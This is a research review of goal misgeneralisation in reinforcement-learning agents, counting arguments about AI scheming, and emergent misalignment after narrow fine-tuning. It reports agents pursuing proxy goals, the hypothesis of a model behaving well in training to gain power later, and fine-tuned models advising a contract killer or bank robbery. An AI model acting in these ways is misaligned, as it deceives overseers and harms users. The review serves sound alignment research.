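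Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent remains competent in a new environment but gets little reward, because its behaviour serves a different goal from the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that the path comes from pursuing some goal, and the other is that it comes from fixed reactions to what is nearby. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low and, on average,

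p_goal(τ) > p_reactions(τ),

where each side is the path's probability averaged over many possible goals or sets of reactions. In a small grid world, simulated paths to the place where the target used to be counted as goal-directed with a probability of 99.99%. For paths that wandered at random after a change of starting point, the figure was 7%. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, so in their main experiments Langosco and colleagues inferred the goal from what the agent did.

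### The coin at the end of the level

These experiments, first published in 2021, used video games that generate a new level for each attempt. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The agent missed the coin less often than an agent would miss an invisible one, so the coin still had some effect on its behaviour.

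Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the error much rarer, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. The network could therefore learn to seek the coin, but the original training levels did not require it to.

Similarly, an agent trained in mazes with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. The agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

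In a third game, the agent collected keys to open chests and got a reward for each chest it opened. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

All these agents used PPO, which trains a critic and an actor. The critic predicts future reward, and the actor chooses actions and learns to favour those that turn out better than the critic predicted. In CoinRun, the critic's prediction was highest at the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. Langosco and colleagues attribute this difference to different inductive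 biases, but the actor and critic also learn from different training signals, which could produce the same result.

### Why an easier proxy might win

A proxy is a goal that earns about as much reward as the intended one in training. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation:

1. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new environments. Otherwise it may only memorise sequences of actions.
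2. Some proxy must go along with the intended goal in training but not in the new environment.

Most practical tasks meet both conditions, so whether the error occurs depends mainly on the inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal if the proxy uses features that are simpler or otherwise favoured by the network, or if it provides more frequent feedback. Moving right, for example, is simpler because the agent doesn't need to recognise a coin. Looking for keys provides more frequent feedback because the agent succeeds more often than if it waits for chests, and collecting keys is a step towards the reward. They compare this with evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care about food and love.

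These reasons fit the results, but Langosco and colleagues did not test them separately. They varied the training levels but not the architecture or optimiser, so their experiments do not show which part of the training setup made "move right" easier to learn.

### Retraining the maze agents

In another maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line placed at random, so it could not rely on position. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The agent seems to have preferred colour to shape.

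Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game used in this test shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. This also cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes of graphics-processor time, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

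The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Testing only red lines would have suggested a fairly stable preference for colour and hidden how much the agents' preferences depended on the seed.

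This happens mostly because of how the agent receives colours. Each picture consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

An agent can find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and the reward is the same in each case. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green channel cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. Its apparent preference for yellow over red is therefore a failure to detect the red line.

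Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training 100 agents on black backgrounds. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. The agents that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents. The original backgrounds contained unequal amounts of the three colours, which probably explains why red and green lines had given such different results with those backgrounds.

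Colour channels do not fully explain the agents' preferences. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that uses only that channel needs some other cue, perhaps shape, to prefer the line. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line that was visible in only one channel against a black background. When they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

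Some behaviours were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Nothing in the ordinary runs showed that this was possible, and nobody could retrain a leading AI model hundreds of times to look for a case like it.

### Shape, colour and earlier goals

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a more recent maze study, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects that each had one of four shapes and one of three colours. Twelve agents had one goal, and the other 96 had a second stage of training with a goal that could differ from the first. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Both this study and the previous one used convolutional networks and PPO, so convolutional agents have no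 general preference for either colour or shape. Brown and Young trained each agent from a single seed, so the results are better evidence about the agents as a group than about any particular combination of goals.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For about 90% of the object pairs left out when fitting the scores, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The scores also showed that the first goal still influenced agents after the second stage.

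Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the goal's value to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features, giving more to those the network learns more readily. Suppose this level is 1, and shape receives 80% of any increase and colour 20%.

| Training | Value of cross | Value of ring | Value of red |
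|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Red ring only | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

At the start of the second stage, a red ring already has a value of 0.2 because it is red. Only 0.8 remains to be learned, so the ring shape gains less value than it would have without the first stage. The cross keeps its full value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. After this stage, the agent values a red cross at 1.16 and a red ring at 1, so it would still prefer its old goal. The spurious feature in image classifiers similarly suppressed the true one by leaving little error to correct.

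Brown and Young also fitted a fuller version of the model, in which training on one feature can change the value of another. They fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, and it then predicted the choices of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

### Training on levels with high regret

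Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to change the learned goal in CoinRun, but the researchers knew which levels to add. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied whether a training method could find such levels by itself. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly by the intended goal. A maze with the cheese away from the corner is usually distinguishing.

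Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward over the training levels. Suppose that 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing and that reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1. An agent that always goes to the corner then averages at least 0.99, while a perfect agent averages 1. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so it may stop at the corner-seeking agent.

The first theorem generalises this example. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let ε be how far training may fall short of the best average reward, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy (a rule for choosing actions) comes within ε of the best average reward in training but pursues the proxy perfectly in the new environment, which substantially reduces its reward on the intended goal. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds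 it or a policy that seeks the cheese depends on the inductive bias, which the theorem does not model.

Regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets:

regret = best possible reward − agent's reward.

Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret under the worst possible choice of levels. The agent that goes to the corner has an average regret of only 0.01 in the example, but its worst-case regret is 1, because an adversary can choose mazes that all have the cheese elsewhere.

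The second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible reward in the new environment, whatever the mixture of levels. This is because, if the agent can see the whole level, a perfect policy has zero regret everywhere, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every mixture of levels. The guarantee holds for any inductive bias, provided that training gets this close to the optimum.

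The theorem also assumes that the adversary can choose any level the agent might face later, and that the reward is correct in those levels. If engineers have not anticipated a situation, the adversary may be unable to produce it, or the reward may favour the wrong behaviour. The guarantee is somewhat weaker when the agent sees only part of the level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested practical approximations in three grid worlds: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and used the same type of network and PPO throughout. They compared ordinary training on random levels with two methods that favour high-regret levels. The first stores high-regret levels from the training set and trains on them repeatedly. The second, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the main experiments,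 these changes could make new distinguishing levels from existing ones but not from ordinary levels.

With ordinary training, agents in the corner and key tasks pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, about 1% was enough to prevent this error. In the corner task, both regret-based methods prevented it with 1% distinguishing levels, and sometimes with fewer.

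The results depended heavily on how the methods estimated regret. ACCEL worked in all three tasks at every share above zero when a separate program calculated the best possible reward. Such a program is feasible for a small maze but not for most real tasks. The practical alternative uses the highest reward the agent has achieved in the level. In the key task, agents seldom did well by chance in distinguishing levels, so this alternative underestimated regret in those levels. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training.

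If the training set contained no levels that distinguished the proxy from the intended goal, the regret-based methods could not select any, but ACCEL still succeeded if its changes to levels could create them. The objective and the choice of levels can therefore overcome the bias towards the proxy without a new architecture, but only if training can generate levels where the proxy fails.

### Counting the possible goals

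If many goals fit the training data, training may seem likely to find an unintended one. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of this argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

The best-known counting argument concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, argued that a non-scheming system needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well would serve all of them. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, in which the possibility deserves substantial weight simply because there seem to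 be many ways to end up with a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. They take the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

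functions fit the training data. If all of these were equally likely, the network would get each new problem right with a probability of 1 in 19,999. In fact, such networks do generalise to new problems.

Neural networks can express functions that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded errors on held-out examples. The resulting networks had almost perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new examples. Such solutions are often close to ones that generalise well, but ordinary training does not reach them.

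The underlying mistake is to give every possibility the same probability without a reason. The result also depends on how one divides the possibilities. If the options are "the coin" and "something else", equal probabilities give the coin agent a 50% chance of learning the intended goal. Splitting "something else" into a thousand separate goals makes that estimate much lower.

This reply refutes the uniform count, but it does not show that the intended goal is likely. The new addition problems were of the same kind as those in training, whereas goal misgeneralisation occurs when the environment changes. The coin agent also generalised well to new levels as long as the coin stayed at the end. Belrose and Pope therefore need more than the failure of the counting argument to support their estimate that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

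### What a valid count would need

In comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected count. Other commenters explained that such a count weights each goal by its simplicity or, better, by the actual inductive bias. As with the function prior, the intended goal's prior probability is divided by the total for all goals that fit the training data. A uniform count gives every goal the same prior probability.

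Suppose a random string of ten bits determines an agent's goal. A goal that takes three bits to specify leaves seven free, so 2⁷ = 128 strings produce it, while only four strings produce a goal that takes eight bits. If the intended goal takes three bits and 100 unintended goals take eight bits each, treating all goals as equally likely gives the intended goal a probability of about 1%. Treating all strings as equally likely gives it 128/528, or 24%. If only ten of the unintended goals fit the training data, this rises to 76%. But if the data also fit an unintended goal that takes just two bits, as "move right" might, it falls to 30%. A preference for simple goals can therefore help or harm, depending on which goals fit the data.

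Nobody knows these probabilities for a large network. Experiments have measured the function prior only for very small networks, and that prior leaves out the effect of the optimiser. It is also unclear how known biases apply to goals. In a review of 16 papers on the inductive biases of SGD, Quintin Pope observed that functions are easy to rank by frequency, but hard to rank by how strongly they incline a network "towards liking geese".

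Belrose and Pope nevertheless argue that a bias towards low frequencies counts against scheming, because a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Their argument is doubtful if the cues are rare, because a system that changed its behaviour only in response to them might score low on measures of frequency, like the earlier rule that returns 1 only when ten bits are all 1.

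A valid count must also establish which goals the training data rule out. Placing the coin at random in a few training levels made "move right" a worse strategy, and the agent learned to seek the coin, even though many stranger rules would also have fitted those levels. One commenter on the essay cites this as evidence against simple counting. The coin agents were far too simple to scheme, however, and another commenter replies that such evidence may not apply to a system that could, because that system would perform well in training whatever its goal, so extra levels would not rule any goals out.

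Finally, the count needs a definition of a goal. Belrose and Pope regard goals as descriptions of behaviour, not as separate components inside a network. It is hard to say what the coin agent's goal was, because its actor moved right while its critic valued the wall. Researchers who count behaviours don't have to decide which was the real goal, but they still have to estimate the probability of each behaviour in new environments. For small agents, they can check these estimates by training hundreds of agents from different seeds.

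## Narrow fine-tuning that produces broad misalignment

The agent that ran past the coin learned its goal from scratch, whereas a language model has already learned how to behave before engineers fine-tune it. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can change much more of that behaviour than the examples cover. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

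### Insecure code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. According to laSexta's Spanish news report on the study, *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. In one such answer, it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a contract killer. The rate of misaligned answers reached 50% in some experiments, according to El Espectador's newspaper report *¿Esclavizar a los humanos?*.

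*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two controls from the original study, neither of which produced broad misalignment. The first used secure code for fine-tuning. The second used the same insecure answers as the main experiment, but the user's request gave a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as testing a security scanner. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the effect.

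Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. A model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

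Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that these rates depend on a small set of questions, the language model that judges the answers, and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets and left out test questions about the subject of the fine-tuning. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the effect does not come from the test questions. But models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in what they did wrong.

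### Two rules that fit the same examples

A model could fit the insecure-code data with the rule "write insecure code when asked for code, and otherwise answer as before" or with the rule "be harmful in general". The rules differ only on requests that are not about code, and the training data contain none. The loss therefore does not favour either rule, and a preference for the broad one must come from elsewhere in the training setup, such as the starting weights, which in fine-tuning are those of a trained model.

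Some direct evidence of such a preference comes from a study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability (cited in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*).

### Changing the learning-rate schedule

If the narrow rule is available but hard to reach, training might find it by a different path through weight space. Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the step size changes during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

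Runs that learn less of the bad advice will usually be less misaligned, so a fair comparison has to take the training loss into account. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which run A had a lower training loss than run B but a better score on the test questions. Their measure is the largest such advantage:

max (score of A − score of B), over all pairs where loss of A < loss of B.

A large value would suggest that some schedule had produced a solution that fits the bad advice without generalising beyond it. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

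| Test questions | Number | Largest advantage in alignment | Largest advantage in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 24 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Harmfulness questions | 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Harmfulness questions | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The advantage is large only when it is measured on few questions. Choosing the largest of many differences favours one inflated by chance, and averaging over more questions removes most of that inflation. On the 320 harmfulness questions, training loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84, so runs that fitted the bad advice better tended to be more misaligned. No schedule produced clearly better alignment at an equal or lower loss.

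The test covers only one model and one data set, and it varies the schedule but not the optimiser. The same small network can learn different rules under SGD, Adam and Muon, but changing one optimiser's schedule may have a much smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may all have ended in the same minimum, or in several minima that behave alike.

Zhang and colleagues also used only low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) and did not compare it with full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA, so training can change the layer in only a few directions. This restriction might favour broad changes by making exceptions harder to learn.

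### Traces of the pretrained model

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that the outcome depends on what the model had learned before fine-tuning. They scored the answers of the pretrained model, which had no instruction or safety training, and compared them question by question with those of the fine-tuned models. The average correlation in harmlessness was 0.30 on both larger sets (1,414 and 320 questions), which corresponds to about 9% of the variance. On the 24 original questions it was 0.28, but with so few questions none of the individual correlations was statistically significant at the 1% level.

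The model's activations, its internal vectors, were better predictors. Zhang and colleagues recorded them as the model read each test question, before any narrow fine-tuning, and fitted a linear model to predict how harmless its answers would be after the fine-tuning. On held-out questions, the linear model explained 22% to 52% of the variance. Activations from the pretrained model worked about as well as those from the instruction-tuned one.

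The questions, rather than the pretrained weights, could explain this pattern, because activations encode what a question is about and some subjects give any misaligned model more opportunity to do harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the fine-tuned models with a pretrained model from another family. If that model predicted the scores equally well, the questions would be a better explanation than the particular weights.

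### A persona, lost safety training or overlap

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why fine-tuning favours the broad rule. Three of them make different predictions about models without safety training and about which questions get misaligned answers.

| Explanation | Model without safety training | Questions most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona | Also becomes misaligned | Those that the persona would answer harmfully |
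| Fine-tuning removes safety training | Changes little, having nothing to lose | Those that the pretrained model already answered badly |
| Training and test prompts overlap inside the model | Also becomes misaligned | Those represented most like the training prompts |

Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, and a model has to imitate all of them to predict the next word. Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on bad advice about cars strengthens a malicious or sarcastic persona, because this makes the advice more probable and so lowers the loss. The persona also behaves badly in other situations, so the misalignment spreads beyond cars.

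They looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour.

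Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that had this effect and found stories about villains and domination. These results fit the persona explanation well, but they show only that such features can control the behaviour, not why gradient descent strengthens them instead of learning a rule about cars.

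Giordani argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes earlier alignment training, so the pretrained model's behaviour returns. In one example, the pretrained and misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave similar probabilities to an answer about wishing to kill dangerous humans, while the instruction-tuned version gave it a much lower probability.

Giordani also compared gradients from insecure code with and without the legitimate reason, and found that they often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Giordani first subtracted the mean from the gradients. Subtracting a shared mean makes two groups look opposed even when they are nearly the same. For example, subtracting the mean of 10 from 9 and 11 gives −1 and +1.

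Wang and colleagues tested the explanation's main prediction with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It was not broadly misaligned at first, but fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Losing safety training therefore cannot be the whole cause. But the model had still been trained as a helpful assistant, and it may have lost some of that training. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened features related to the assistant's identity as well as to safety.

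Scores for individual questions also fit a simple return to the pretrained model badly. Zhang and colleagues give these harmlessness scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

| Question | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed up with a husband | 67.9 | 99.1 | 93.7 |
| Views on gender roles | 77.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Making money quickly | 86.6 | 97.1 | 79.8 |
| Feeling bored | 97.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 |

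The pretrained model did worst on the first two questions, where the fine-tuned model was still almost harmless. On the other two, the fine-tuned model was worse than the pretrained one.

How quickly a model recovers should also indicate whether its safety training is gone. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code to 0.1% with 35 small steps of training on secure code, and to 0.5% with correct health advice. This suggests that the safety training was suppressed but still present. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate recovery at first, which was largely explained by differences in answer length. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

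**Overlapping prompts.** A single linear layer shows how a change could spread without any persona. The layer turns a prompt's vector x into the output Wx. If e is the error on a training prompt x, a gradient step with squared loss changes W by −η e xᵀ. The output for an unrelated prompt z then changes by

−η e (x · z).

The unrelated prompt's output changes by the same amount as the training prompt's output, multiplied by the overlap between their two vectors. If both vectors have length 1 and an overlap of 0.6, the unrelated prompt's output moves 60% as far in the same direction. Examples showing that the unrelated prompt should keep its old answer would correct this, but a narrow data set has none.

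Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in large models. The more the activations for test prompts overlapped with those for training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly the two sets changed. In a middle layer, a curve based on this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similarly they changed, measured at the last token of each prompt. Overlap with random directions explained 3%. In the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%. These results describe changes in activations, which need not lead to harmful answers.

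Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks within the same subject. Training on harmful medical advice thus affected financial advice more than it affected summaries of medical text.

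The explanations can each be partly true. A persona could be the direction in which the answers move, and overlap could determine how far each one moves. Domingues and colleagues note that the explanations are based on different models, data and training setups, so existing results cannot be used to test them against one another.

### How much comes from pretraining

Experiments that change the pretraining data give the most direct evidence of its influence. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 6.9 billion weights that were pretrained on different amounts of text about AI systems. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened this effect but did not remove it. The scores measure misalignment in general, so they are indirect evidence about how fine-tuning on bad advice leads to broad misalignment.

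Askin and colleagues measured how far the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread to other domains, using a small transformer pretrained on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, neither of them harmful, and they labelled one "misaligned". They raised its share of the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%, then fine-tuned the model to give that kind of answer in one domain. On the hardest task, the spread to other domains rose from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. Pretraining data can therefore affect how widely fine-tuning generalises, though not for every task.

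There is much less evidence about architecture. Emergent misalignment occurs in several model families and at many sizes, so it does not depend on the details of one design. But these models are all transformers pretrained on similar text, and either the architecture or the text could explain why they all show the effect. The training signal seems to matter less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers without showing it examples of them.

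None of these studies compared optimisers, so the optimiser's contribution is unknown. Gradient descent in general probably contributes, because each update also affects whatever the model represents similarly. Pretraining mostly determines which prompts are similar and which characters the model can imitate. On present evidence, the preference for the broad rule comes more from the pretrained weights than from the architecture or the optimiser. A stronger test would pretrain one architecture on two different text collections, fine-tune both models on the same bad advice with several optimisers, and compare them at equal training loss.
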